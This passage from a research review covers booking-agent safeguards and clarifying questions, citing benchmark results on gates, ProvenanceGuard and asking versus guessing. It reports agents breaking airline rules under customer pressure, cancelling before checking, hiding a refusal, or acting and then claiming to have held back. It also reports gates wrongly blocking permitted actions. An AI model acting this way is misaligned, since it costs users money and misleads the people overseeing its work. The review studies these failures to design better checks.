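Without reasoning, the agent often repeated finished steps. In one run it wrote that a step was "already marked DONE in the checklist, but we proceed", and then repeated the step. A booking agent that did this might reserve a second room when the user only asked whether the hotel was booked.

Reasoning removed much of the problem, and the checklist then added nothing on these ten-step projects. On larger projects with more dependencies between steps, the checklist still raised the reasoning agent's success rate from 63% to 88%. Surprisingly, the agent without reasoning did better with a list it kept itself (70%) than with the accurate checklist (55%), even though nobody checked the entries in its own list. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an agent follows a step's status more closely when it writes the status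 down than when it reads it.

### Enforcing the order of steps

XFlow sets the order of steps in software rather than in the prompt. A developer describes the workflow in a format that people can read and a program can run. The harness treats the agent's output as a proposal until it has been checked, and can keep a sensitive tool locked until the record shows an earlier step has happened. For instance, the payment tool might unlock only after the user has confirmed the flight.

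Li and colleagues tested this on the customer service tasks of τ³-bench, a later version of tau-bench. Besides success, they measured compliance, the share of runs in which the agent followed the policy document's rules. In the airline tasks, XFlow raised compliance from 91.8% to 100% with the small model Qwen3.5-9B, while success rose only from 61.2% to 62.0%. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compliance rose from 87.8% to 93.9% and success from 81.6% to 85.7%.

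The telephone support tasks show why task success and rule-following need separate measures. Without XFlow, DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded in 99.1% of them but followed the rules in only 63.7%. With XFlow, both figures were 100%. In the retail tasks, however, success fell by about two percentage points with each model when XFlow was used.

In one pair of airline runs, the simulated customer wanted a passenger's surname changed from Lee to Garcia. Both agents made the change and both runs passed. The agent without XFlow asked only whether the passenger's date of birth was still correct, and it treated the "yes" as permission to go ahead. The agent with XFlow asked the customer to confirm the name change and waited for the answer. Skipping that confirmation did no harm in the run without XFlow, because the customer had also said to just update the name. But if the agent had misunderstood the new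 name, the customer would have had no chance to correct it.

### Gates, and what they wrongly refuse

A gate is a short piece of ordinary code between the agent and a tool. It checks the agent's proposed action against the database and a written rule, then either allows the action or rejects it with a reason. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, added four gates to the airline tasks of τ²-Bench. One rejected cancellations that the fare rules didn't allow.

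Without the gates, 78% of the failures observed with GPT-4o mini produced no error message. The booking software accepted the forbidden change, so the agent had no sign that anything was wrong. The gates raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and its chance of succeeding in all five of five attempts from 8% to 26%. With GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, though the researchers haven't repeated that experiment. Gates are especially effective against false information. In one task, the customer gives a misleading account to get a cancellation, but the gate checks the reservation record instead.

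Zhang and colleagues built a similar gate for the same airline. With it, Qwen3-235B's success rate rose from 39% to 54%, and the share of runs with at least one change that wasn't in the reference solution fell from 54% to 35%. They also tried a softer version, which warned the agent but let it repeat the action. The strict gate let no rule-breaking changes through, but the softer one let through eight, typically after the simulated customer had pressed the agent. In one of these runs, the agent decided to cancel a reservation "as a goodwill gesture".

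The same gate made no clear difference to Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely broke the airline's rules. Most of its mistakes were wrong flights, payments or passenger details in actions that the rules allowed, so a gate that checks fare rules would not catch them.

A gate can also refuse actions that the agent should take. Reddy and colleagues audited the four gates and a fifth candidate, counting a refusal as wrong if the reference solution included the action.

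| What the gate checked | Refusals | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the reservation could be cancelled | 161 | 0 |
| Whether the agent had read a record before changing it | 90 | 20 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 40 |
| Restrictions on basic economy fares | 18 | 3 |
| Changes to the number of passengers | 9 | 0 |

In total, 63 of the 320 refusals were wrong, about one in five. Almost all the benefit came from the cancellation gate, which made no mistakes, while the baggage gate was nearly always wrong. Code applies a badly written rule as reliably as a good one, so developers have to test each gate separately.

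Zhang and colleagues' airline gate did well by this standard. It blocked none of the 49 changes in the reference solutions. In live runs it refused one correct change, because the agent had attempted it before the cabin upgrade that would have made it permissible. A gate did much worse on PM-Bench, where an agent has to recognise from ordinary text when a planned task is due. It refused about 22 actions per run, 17 of them correct, and Qwen3.6-35B scored 55%, compared with 63% without help. A database can show whether a fare is refundable, but not whether a traveller who says "that one looks good" has made up their mind.

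Correctly refusing an action doesn't complete the booking. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the same gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which found no permitted alternative and failed all five runs. That is better than a forbidden cancellation, but the fare may rise while the agent tries again.

### Tracing an action to the user's words

A gate of this kind "decides eligibility, not intent", as Zhang and colleagues put it. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, try to check intent as well. Provenance is the record of where something came from. Their system, ProvenanceGuard, stops each action that would change something and looks for its origin in the user's request and the results of earlier tool calls. It uses a language model to answer three questions in turn:

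1. Does the tool fit the current step? If the user wants to request $30 from Daniel, a tool that sends Daniel money fails.
2. Does every value have a source? For each parameter p with value v, there must be some evidence e, in the request q or the history h, from which v follows. In the paper's notation, this is ∀(p, v) ∃e ∈ E(q, h): DerivedFrom(p, v, e). A payment of $1,700 passes if the user owes two months' rent at $850. Text that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email, is exempt.
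3. Is this the only action that fits? If a different action would also pass the first two tests, the request leaves a choice open, and the agent has to stop. The model that answers this question doesn't see the proposed action, so it can't simply make excuses for it.

An agent that set "insurance" to "yes" for the Lisbon flight would fail the second question, because nothing in the traveller's request supports it. But this check works only if insurance is a parameter. An agent that uses a website may click "Continue" on a page where the insurance box is already ticked, and then there is no insurance value to trace to the request.

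She and colleagues compared ProvenanceGuard with a simpler check, in which a model reads the same definitions and decides in one step whether the action is misaligned. They tested 11 models as the checker on two sets of recorded runs. In the first set, where the users' requests mostly lacked some necessary information, the simple check missed 44.3% of the misaligned runs and ProvenanceGuard missed 2.1%. In the second, a set of office tasks called WorkBench, the simple check missed 32.4% and ProvenanceGuard missed 18.7%. The gain on WorkBench depended on which model was the checker. GPT-5 missed only 2.3% with the simple check and did no better with ProvenanceGuard.

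ProvenanceGuard interrupted 13.0% of the successful WorkBench runs, compared with 31.2% for the simple check. Some of those interruptions may have been justified, since WorkBench doesn't record whether a request was ambiguous. On the 34 runs in the first set that the researchers had judged aligned, ProvenanceGuard interrupted slightly more often than the simple check, 14.5% against 10.9%, but 34 runs are too few to tell whether the difference is real. The full check cost about one cent per run with commercial models and took about three seconds with a fast one. The interruptions are a bigger drawback than the cost, which is trivial for a $1,380 trip.

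### Sharing the plan with the user

Magentic-UI shows its plan as a list that the user can edit, and doesn't start until the user accepts it. In a study with 12 participants, Mozannar and colleagues found that people often edited the plan to add personal preferences. This suggests that a draft plan can remind people of conditions they left out of their request. For example, a traveller who reads "choose the cheapest room within 2 km of the venue" may realise that they also want a quiet one.

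Reading and editing the plan had limits, though. Some participants changed the plan, but the agent carried on as before. One noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and said this defeated the point, but decided to trust it anyway.

Mozannar and colleagues also tested the system on GAIA questions with a simulated user, played by a language model. The success rate rose from 30.3% to 51.9%, even though the agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks. But the simulated user had a human-written plan for each question, and it supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. The agent was therefore helped by a user who already knew how to do the task, whereas many people delegate a booking because they would rather not work that out.

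In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 participants used an assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo for six simulated everyday tasks, including a flight booking and a trip to Japan. Some participants could edit the plan, some could supervise each action, some could do both and some could do neither. The assistant's initial plan was sound for three tasks and flawed for the other three.

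Most people trusted the flawed plans. Among participants who couldn't edit them, between 79% and 97% said they expected a correct outcome, depending on the task and the group. One plan put two currency transactions into a single step, and the assistant carried out only one of them because it can take only one action per step. The plan looks fine to anyone who doesn't know about that limit.

Editing fixed that plan for a few people, raising the share of correct results from zero to between 10% and 13%. But editing made the sound plans worse on average. In a task about setting an alarm, the share of correct results fell from 95% to 75% when people edited the plan and then let the assistant work alone. Supervising the assistant's actions helped most with the trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the assistant tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request, and supervision raised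 the share of correct results from 6% to 23%. Across all six tasks, people who both edited the plan and supervised the actions got 56% right, against 54% for those who did neither, and involvement made the work more demanding.

Current models surely write fewer flawed plans than GPT-3.5-turbo, which is long out of date, but that doesn't make people better at finding the remaining flaws. A user who has seen twenty good plans may read the next one less closely.

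### When every step serves the wrong goal

If the agent mistakes the conference dates for the flight dates, every step of its plan will go toward a trip on which the user misses the talk.

All the checks can pass. The steps happen in the right order, and the airline's rules allow the purchase. A solver confirms that the trip meets every condition in the code, and at $1,150 it is well under budget. Both dates come straight from the user's message. ProvenanceGuard's third question doesn't help here, because the system takes the current step from the agent's own plan. A Tuesday departure would also fit the original request, but it doesn't fit the step "book a flight on 12 May". She et al. acknowledge this weakness. They considered having the guard work out its own plan from the request, but decided that this would take longer and that the guard's plan might also be wrong.

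The flight task in He and colleagues' study contains a similar trap, apparently by accident. The user has an important meeting next Wednesday and asks for a flight from London to Amsterdam tomorrow morning, returning tomorrow night. Unless tomorrow is that Wednesday, the flights are on the wrong day for the meeting. The researchers counted a plan that followed the request literally as correct, and by that scoring the assistant working alone succeeded 98% of the time.

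A check can catch a misread goal only if it starts from something other than the plan. A second model could receive only the original request and the finished itinerary, and judge whether the trip would serve the traveller's purpose. None of these studies tested that. The plan could also state the results of its actions. A traveller who asked to depart on Wednesday 12 May could easily accept a plan that repeats those words, but would have a reason to object if it added that they would land on Thursday morning, a day after the conference opens.

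## When should the agent stop and ask?

Before searching for flights, the agent could ask: "The conference opens on Wednesday morning. Shall I book the flight for Tuesday evening?" The traveller would answer in one word and not miss the talk. But if the agent asked about every detail the request leaves open, the traveller would spend longer answering than it takes to book the trip by hand.

### What a question is worth

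In the 1950s and 1960s, statisticians and decision theorists worked out how to calculate what a piece of information is worth to someone making a decision. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied similar reasoning to software assistants. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft research prototype that read the user's incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

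LookOut chose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the outcome. If p is the probability that the user wants an action, the expected utility of taking it is:

p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

Here u is the value of each outcome. The formulas for asking and for doing nothing have the same form, with different values.

The comparison between guessing and asking becomes simpler if a right guess costs nothing and a question always settles the matter. Let p now be the agent's confidence in its best guess, L the cost of a wrong guess and c the cost of a question, including the interruption. Guessing then costs (1 − p) × L on average, and the agent should ask when:

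(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose the agent is 85% confident that the traveller wants to fly on Tuesday, and an interruption costs the traveller the equivalent of $5. If a wrong ticket would waste $400, guessing costs $60 on average, so the agent should ask. If the airline changes tickets for $10, guessing costs only $1.50 on average, so the agent should go ahead. To skip the question, the agent would need to be more than 98.75% confident with the first ticket but only more than 50% confident with the second, so it has to read the fare conditions before deciding whether to ask.

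The same calculation sorts the other open details of the Lisbon request. The figures are only illustrative.

| The agent's guess | Confidence | Cost if wrong | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The traveller wants a return flight | 99% | $400 | $4 | Go ahead |
| The traveller accepts a non-refundable fare | 70% | $200 | $60 | Ask |
| "Near the venue" means within walking distance | 90% | $60 | $6 | Ask |
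| The traveller prefers an aisle seat | 50% | $8 | $4 | Go ahead |

The agent is least sure about the seat, but a wrong guess hardly matters. The venue isn't in the table because the agent can look it up on the conference website instead of asking.

An agent that works in the background also has to consider doing nothing. Suppose the organisers email the traveller about a speakers' dinner with few places. Missing a dinner they wanted would cost the traveller $50, an unwanted reservation would cost $40, and a question still costs $5. The agent should ignore the email if the probability that the traveller wants to go is below 10%, reserve a place if it is above 87.5%, and ask if it is in between. LookOut had two such thresholds, which users could set directly.

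### When the confidence is wrong

The rule depends on p, which the agent has to estimate. If the agent is 99% confident about the Tuesday flight when it should be only 85% confident, it will expect to lose $4 by guessing and won't ask, although the true average loss is $60.

Language models often make this mistake. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, compared GPT-5.1's stated confidence with its actual success on five sets of shopping, household and web tasks. The model was overconfident on all five with each of three prompting methods, and the average gap ranged from 24 to 66 percentage points. If an agent that is 24 points too confident reports 99% confidence, it will be right only 75% of the time, so guessing on the $400 ticket would really cost $100 on average.

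The answer may also leave some doubt. If p′ is the agent's chance of choosing correctly after it hears the answer, the agent should ask when:

(p′ − p) × L > c

If a wrong choice would cost $50 and the agent is 85% confident, a clear answer would save $7.50 on average, so a question that costs $5 is worth asking. But if the traveller is likely to reply "whichever is easier", raising the agent's confidence only to 90%, the question would save $2.50 on average and isn't worth asking. An answer can also make matters worse, for instance if the traveller misremembers the date of the talk and the agent had it right.

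### When mistakes are permanent

Most learning software improves by trying things and seeing what works. This is a bad method when a mistake can't be repaired, so the agent needs somebody to ask. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how often it has to ask. The paper defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, which can be much smaller than the word suggests.

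In their model, the agent faces T situations one after another. In each, it either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Let μ_t be the probability that the agent's choice in situation t avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T situations is the product μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_T. Its regret is the mentor's chance of doing so minus its own.

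Small risks add up over many guesses, just as small errors do over a long task. If an agent makes 5,000 guesses, each with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, it has less than a 1% chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent asks for help in a shrinking share of situations as the number of time steps T grows, its worst-case expected regret approaches 1. This means that in some settings the agent will almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor it asks for help never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many groups, so that the agent can learn nothing about one group from an answer about another. An agent that asks too rarely never asks about most groups and has to guess whenever it meets them.

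The proven result is more hopeful when the mentor's way of choosing belongs to a family that is simple enough to learn. The agent's regret and its rate of asking can then both approach zero. The algorithm keeps a set of possible rules for what the mentor would do and gives more weight to those that fit the answers so far. It asks occasionally at random, and also whenever the situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is considering.

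This supports a sensible habit for a booking agent, which is to ask when a trip is unlike any it has booked for this user before. But the guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy.
- An action the mentor chose in one situation is almost as good in a similar one.
- The agent knows in advance which family the mentor's policy belongs to.

The first assumption no longer holds if the traveller changes their mind. The second is doubtful for fares, because two tickets can look almost identical but have opposite refund rules.

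The agent's questions may also take a very long time to become rare. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the proven upper limit on the share of situations in which the agent asks shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(4n + 2)), where T is the number of situations and n is the number of features that describe each one. After a million situations, which is more trips than any traveller books, that factor is 10% with one feature but still 72% with ten. An actual agent might ask less often than the limit allows.

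Plaut and colleagues do not resolve the harder case, where an irreversible action changes what the agent can do later. Bookings are an example, since paying for a flight fixes the hotel dates.

### What missing details cost

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the data company Scale AI, measured how well agents cope with incomplete requests. The researchers removed details from the instructions for tasks in three existing tests, producing 285 incomplete versions. They sorted the missing details into four kinds, illustrated here with travel requests.

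| Missing information | What the agent doesn't know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What result the user wants | "Sort out Lisbon": a booking or a list of options? |
| Constraint | The limits the result must meet | "Book a reasonable flight": how much may it cost? |
| Input | Where to find what it needs | "Use my saved details": in which account? |
| Context | Background the user takes for granted | "Stay where the team is staying": which team? |

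Instinct's unwanted restaurant booking probably involved the first kind, since the user wanted a list of tables and not a reservation.

Pu and colleagues then ran each version several times to see whether the missing detail mattered. They called the detail outcome-critical if the agent always failed without it, divergent if the results varied, and benign if the agent reliably worked it out. This is a better test than asking whether a request sounds vague. "Book me a flight to Lisbon" doesn't name an airport, but Lisbon has only one that a passenger from Boston would use.

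In one of the three tests, MCP-Atlas, agents use various software tools. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Complete request | One detail missing | One missing, may ask | Two missing | Two missing, may ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 60.5% | 73.7% | 38.7% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 50.0% | 71.1% | 43.5% | 72.6% |
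| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 44.7% | 68.4% | 40.3% | 77.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 44.7% | 76.3% | 35.5% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 52.6% | 63.2% | 38.7% | 66.1% |

Asking questions recovered much, but not all, of the lost performance, even though the simulated user had the complete request and would answer any question about the missing details. When they could ask, four of the five models did better with two details missing than with one. Models may be more likely to ask when a request is obviously incomplete, but the two groups also contained different tasks, which could also explain the difference.

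The drops in success rates are larger than a typical user would see. This is because the researchers chose tasks that three leading models could complete, which explains the perfect scores in the first column, and because they had classed half of the MCP-Atlas versions as outcome-critical. But the success rates are a form of pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, and this is too generous for bookings.

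How the user leaves something out also matters. The researchers replaced some details with vague phrases, such as "the file", instead of deleting them. These phrases could be particularly hard for agents because they often confidently assumed the wrong meaning. A traveller who asks for "the usual hotel" may therefore be worse off than one who doesn't mention a hotel at all.

### How many questions are enough?

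The models differed greatly in how often they asked. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points from being able to ask, but GPT-5.2 gained less than half as much per question. But on the programming tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of runs and gained nothing.

Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Sonnet 4.5 about its user, which in effect changed how disruptive a question would be. When the instructions described a supervisor sitting beside the agent and waiting to help, it asked 266 questions in 300 runs, and its average progress through the tasks rose by 25.6 percentage points. When they described a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and its progress rose by 16.7 points.

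The 142 extra questions therefore added 8.9 points, less than half as much per question as the executive's 124 questions. This is consistent with the agent asking its most useful questions first. It also suggests a user can influence the trade-off with a sentence such as "I'm in meetings all day, so only ask if it affects the dates or the price."

Requiring an explicit plan had a similar effect. In a comparison of ways to instruct GPT-5.2, the model asked questions most often when it had to write one. Planning may help an agent notice what it doesn't know. For example, writing "book a hotel near the venue for three nights" may lead it to check whether the user wants three nights.

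### Early and late answers

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) from the consultancy PwC studied when an answer is most useful. They tested four models on 84 of the incomplete tasks from *LHAW*, in more than 6,000 runs. The agent couldn't ask questions. Instead, a message from the user supplied the missing detail after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the task's usual number of actions. For comparison, some runs had the complete request from the start and others never received the detail.

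These are some of the results, again counting a task as a success if at least one of three attempts worked.

| Missing detail and test | From the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
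| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through a task did almost as well as those that had it from the start, but agents that learned it at 70% did no better than those that never learned it. Details about inputs lost their value more gradually, perhaps because an agent can find some of them by exploring.

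According to the paper's abstract, supplying any kind of detail after the halfway point gives worse results than never supplying it. This contradicts the paper's results on SWE-Bench Pro, where all four kinds of detail still helped when supplied 70% or 90% of the way through the task. Agents that learned a constraint at 90%, for example, succeeded in 68% of cases, compared with 56% for those that never learned it. The claim fits some of the MCP-Atlas results, such as those for inputs supplied at 90%, but the samples there were small. The goal figures come from 18 combinations of task and model, so the fall from 78% to 39% is a fall from 14 successes to seven.

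Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a simple model. Let C(t) be the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depended on the missing detail. The value of learning the detail at time t is then at most:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

V(0) is the value of a clarification at the start of the task. If 60% of the actions so far depended on the departure date, learning the right date now is worth at most 40% of V(0).

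In the model, every such action is a lasting commitment, which doesn't suit bookings. An agent that has run 20 searches for Wednesday instead of Tuesday can repeat them with little harm to the traveller. If it then pays for a non-refundable ticket on the wrong day, that one action causes most of the loss. The programming results may have held up because an agent can rewrite its code until the end of the task. A booking agent therefore needs to ask before the first action that is expensive to undo. Asking about the goal earlier still saves work, because nearly every search depends on the goal.

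The researchers also let three models decide when to ask, in 100 sessions each on simulated office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question coming halfway through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

These rates can change from one setup to another. On office tasks from the same test, Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs, Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. The two studies used different selections of tasks and different software around the model, so a company can't assume a model will ask as often in its product as in a published test.

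### Knowing when to hold back

Those models date from around the end of 2025. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including the more recent GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other task differs in a single respect that gives the agent a reason to refuse or ask, such as a missing parameter, conflicting instructions or a tool that fails.

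An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that decides at random can expect at most 25%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out, but held back in only 59.1% of the tasks they shouldn't have.

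Models differ widely in how well they act and hold back, which average scores don't show. Gemini 3 Flash acted correctly 91.7% of the time but held back correctly only 43.6% of the time. Opus 4.7 was the only model better at holding back (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%). By the ask-or-act rule, a traveller with a non-refundable fare would prefer Opus 4.7, while somebody making free restaurant reservations might prefer Gemini 3 Flash.

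The rule also implies that an agent should be more careful when an action changes something, because mistakes are then more serious. The models showed no clear sign of this extra care. They correctly held back in 58.5% of the tasks that called for such a change and 61.8% of those that called only for information.

In one task, the user asked the agent to cancel a flight and rebook, but the conditions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models pointed out the contradiction only after they had cancelled the flight, when the traveller had already lost the seat. They should have checked that a suitable replacement existed, and asked about the conflict, before cancelling.

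Not every failure was an unwanted action. These were the results in the tasks where the agent should have held back:

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and explained or asked | 59.9% |
| Stopped without telling the user that it was declining | 17.8% |
| Carried on as if nothing were wrong | 19.7% |
| Took the action, then reported that it had held back | 2.6% |

An agent that stops without explanation does no direct damage, but the traveller may think a booking is under way while fares go up. The case in the last row is rare but much worse, because the user has no reason to look for a charge.

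More capable models weren't reliably better at holding back. Claude and Gemini models improved at holding back across generations, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting but worse at holding back. In 74% of the failures where the warning sign appeared only during the task, the agent had seen the sign in a tool's output and gone ahead anyway, so better searching would not have prevented those failures.

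A language model generated the tasks, but human reviewers judged 94–98% of a sample to be well designed. Each model attempted each task only once, so small differences between models mean little. The study's main lesson for models released since then is that a high success rate on ordinary tasks is weak evidence of restraint.

### Choosing the question

An agent with a single confidence score can't tell whether it is unsure which of 40 similar hotels is best or unsure what the traveller wants. More searching helps in the first case, and asking the traveller helps in the second.

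Before each action in Matsnev's method, the model rates how incomplete the user's request is, from 0 for a request with only one reasonable interpretation to 1 for one that lacks critical details. If the rating is 0.5 or higher, the agent has to ask the user. The model scores its confidence in the action separately.

Matsnev tested the method by removing details from half of the requests in a simulated online shop and a simulated household. The measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of an agent's questions that were necessary with the share of incomplete requests that it asked about. Averaged over five models, the method improved the F1 score in the household by 73% compared with using a single confidence score, and by 36% compared with a version that also kept its earlier scores.

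The averages include some poor results. In the shop, GPT-5.1 asked about only 10.5% of the incomplete requests, while GLM-4.7 asked about 83%. About three-quarters of the requests GPT-5.1 asked about were complete. The cut-off also strongly affected some models' results. When Matsnev raised it from 0.5 to 0.75, the share of incomplete shop requests that DeepSeek-v3.2 asked about fell from 70% to 14%.

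The method slightly reduced the agents' average success rate at the tasks themselves, from 28.6% with the simplest prompt to 27.0%. Matsnev found runs in which the agent spent most of its reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on what to do next. The cut-off also ignores how much money is at stake, which is a drawback for bookings. The agent asks at the same level of doubt whether a mistake would cost $10 or $400.

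Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a separate model to write the questions. During training, the researchers know the user's true goal, G, and can measure how much a question and its answer help a model to predict it. The reward is:

R = (1 / n) × [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)]

Here x is the conversation so far, Q the question, A the answer and n the length of the written goal in tokens. P(G | x) is the probability the model gives to the exact text of the goal, G, given x. If the typical probability per token rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the reward is log(0.6 / 0.5), or about 0.18. A question such as "Is there anything else I should know?" earns almost no reward if the user just says no. The simulated user in training revealed information only in reply to specific, relevant questions, so the model couldn't earn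 rewards with vague ones.

Deng and colleagues trained the model on tau-bench's retail tasks and tested it with five agents on retail and airline tasks. Success rose by 3.7% on average, with 0.3 extra steps per task. In a comparison using one weak agent, an untrained model's questions did not help on retail tasks and lowered airline success from 14.3% to 13.3%. The trained model raised airline success to 17.3% and asked less than a third as often.

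Training on questions that another language model judged to be good had the opposite effect, lowering the success rate on airline tasks to 8.0%. A question can be polite, relevant and well phrased without getting the agent the information it needs.

This design is poorly suited to bookings because the question-writing model acts only after the agent has used a tool and seen the result. That is early enough if the tool was a flight search but too late if it was a purchase. The reward also measures how much information is gained without considering how much it matters, so learning the traveller's seat preference could earn as much as learning whether they need a refundable fare.

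Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, combined a similar reward with a second one for asking only when a request is ambiguous. In their experiments, models guided only by a prompt either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. The method tries to teach models both when to ask and what to ask, which are separate skills.

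How the agent asks also matters. In *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2026) let agents send either ordinary text or a form generated for the occasion. Text often helped more with completing the task, while forms led to better responses and suited users' preferences better. Agents that could choose between the two usually did best. The users were simulated, so the study can't show how real people would feel about filling in forms.

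For the Lisbon trip, a short form could offer Tuesday evening at $1,380 and Monday evening at $1,560, with a separate line for the refundable fare. A form also avoids a common fault that Pu and colleagues found, where an agent packs several questions into one and gets answers to only some of them, or no clear answer to any. But a form can only offer options the agent has thought of, so if the traveller's real concern is that they can't sleep on planes, a text box is more likely to reveal it.

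### Users who answer badly

Most of these tests used simulated users who knew what they wanted and answered honestly when asked. In *Beyond Oracle Communication*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) instead simulated users who left out details, stated things that weren't true and phrased requests ambiguously. These users also had limited patience. A question used up some of it, and a rejected proposal used up more. When their patience ran out, the agent had to act on what it knew.

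The simulated users could also change their minds without saying so, sometimes because of the agent's own question. If the agent asks whether the Lisbon hotel should have a gym, the traveller may think about what else they want and decide that a quiet room matters more than being close to the venue. Unless the agent asks again, it will book according to the old preference.

The researchers compared several published methods for asking with an agent that never asked, using DeepSeek V4 Pro. These are some of the success rates:

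| Method | Online shop | Retail service | Airline service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 52.5% | 49.9% | 46.6% |
| Just Ask, a plain asking strategy | 54.8% | 67.6% | 55.3% |
| BED-LLM, which chooses questions by expected information | 56.0% | 70.2% | 59.0% |
| Belief Graph | 45.6% | 62.3% | 51.1% |

Asking helped much more in the service tasks, where agents change orders and reservations, than in the shop. The airline figures varied by several points between repeated runs, so the ranking of the asking methods there is uncertain. Asking still helped when users gave bad answers, which is encouraging because travellers are unlikely to answer every question well.

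In the shop, however, Belief Graph did worse than never asking. Its questions recovered only 14% of the hidden information, compared with 34% for Just Ask, and still used up the user's patience. This is the case in which p′ hardly exceeds p, so asking helps the agent little and leaves it less room to correct a mistake.

Asking also helped when retail users had changed their minds. In those cases, agents succeeded 56% of the time with Just Ask and 33% without asking. An agent therefore has reason to recheck an important condition late in a long task, even if the user answered a question about it at the start.

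To see whether such problems arise in practice, the researchers examined 16,596 sessions from an unnamed commercial agent platform. Two automated judges compared each user's messages with a record of what the user wanted. They found some mismatch in 23.7% of the sessions on which they agreed. Those sessions needed more tool calls and received lower ratings. The company hasn't released the data, and the figure doesn't show how many bookings go wrong, because a mismatch doesn't mean that the task failed. But it suggests that an agent that takes every message at face value will often misunderstand the task from the start.

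An agent can guard against some bad answers by comparing them with what it already knows. If the traveller replies that the talk is on Thursday but the conference programme lists it for Wednesday, the agent should mention the programme and ask which is right. Repeating the original question would try the traveller's patience without revealing the conflict.

### Interruptions against silent guesses

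Every question is a small burden that the user notices, but a guess usually does no harm, and the user notices it only when it goes wrong. A company that listens to complaints may therefore hear more about tiresome questions than about lucky guesses, and make its agent ask too rarely.

If an agent is 85% confident about the departure day on each of a hundred trips, asking every time would cost $500 in total. Guessing would lead to about 15 mistakes, which would cost $6,000 if each meant losing a $400 ticket, but only $150, less than the questions, if each meant a $10 change fee. Asking too much mostly wastes users' time, but asking too little about expensive, irreversible choices can lose them far more. So an agent that can't estimate its own confidence well should lean towards asking about non-refundable fares and guessing about seats.

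This argument works only while c stays small. A user who gets ten questions may start to answer without reading them, which makes the later answers less reliable and raises c. Horvitz also pointed out that how disruptive an interruption is depends on what the user is doing. LookOut waited longer before offering help with a long email, because people needed time to read it. A booking agent could collect its minor questions and send them together, but interrupt at once if a fare is about to expire.

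Waiting can also cost money. Suppose the traveller is asleep and there is a 10% chance that the fare will rise by $60 before they reply. The delay adds an average of $6 to the cost of asking, for a total of $11. That is still much less than the $60 the agent would lose on average by guessing with a $400 ticket, but it is too much for a ticket with a $10 change fee.

The agent also needs to know what to do if the user doesn't reply. Treating silence as a yes would make the question pointless. For the Lisbon flight, the agent could keep searching, compare hotels and prepare both itineraries without committing the traveller to anything. Horvitz similarly recommended that software do less, but do it correctly, when it is uncertain. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user.

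As with the gym's waitlist, no answer from the user can authorise a loss that falls on somebody else.

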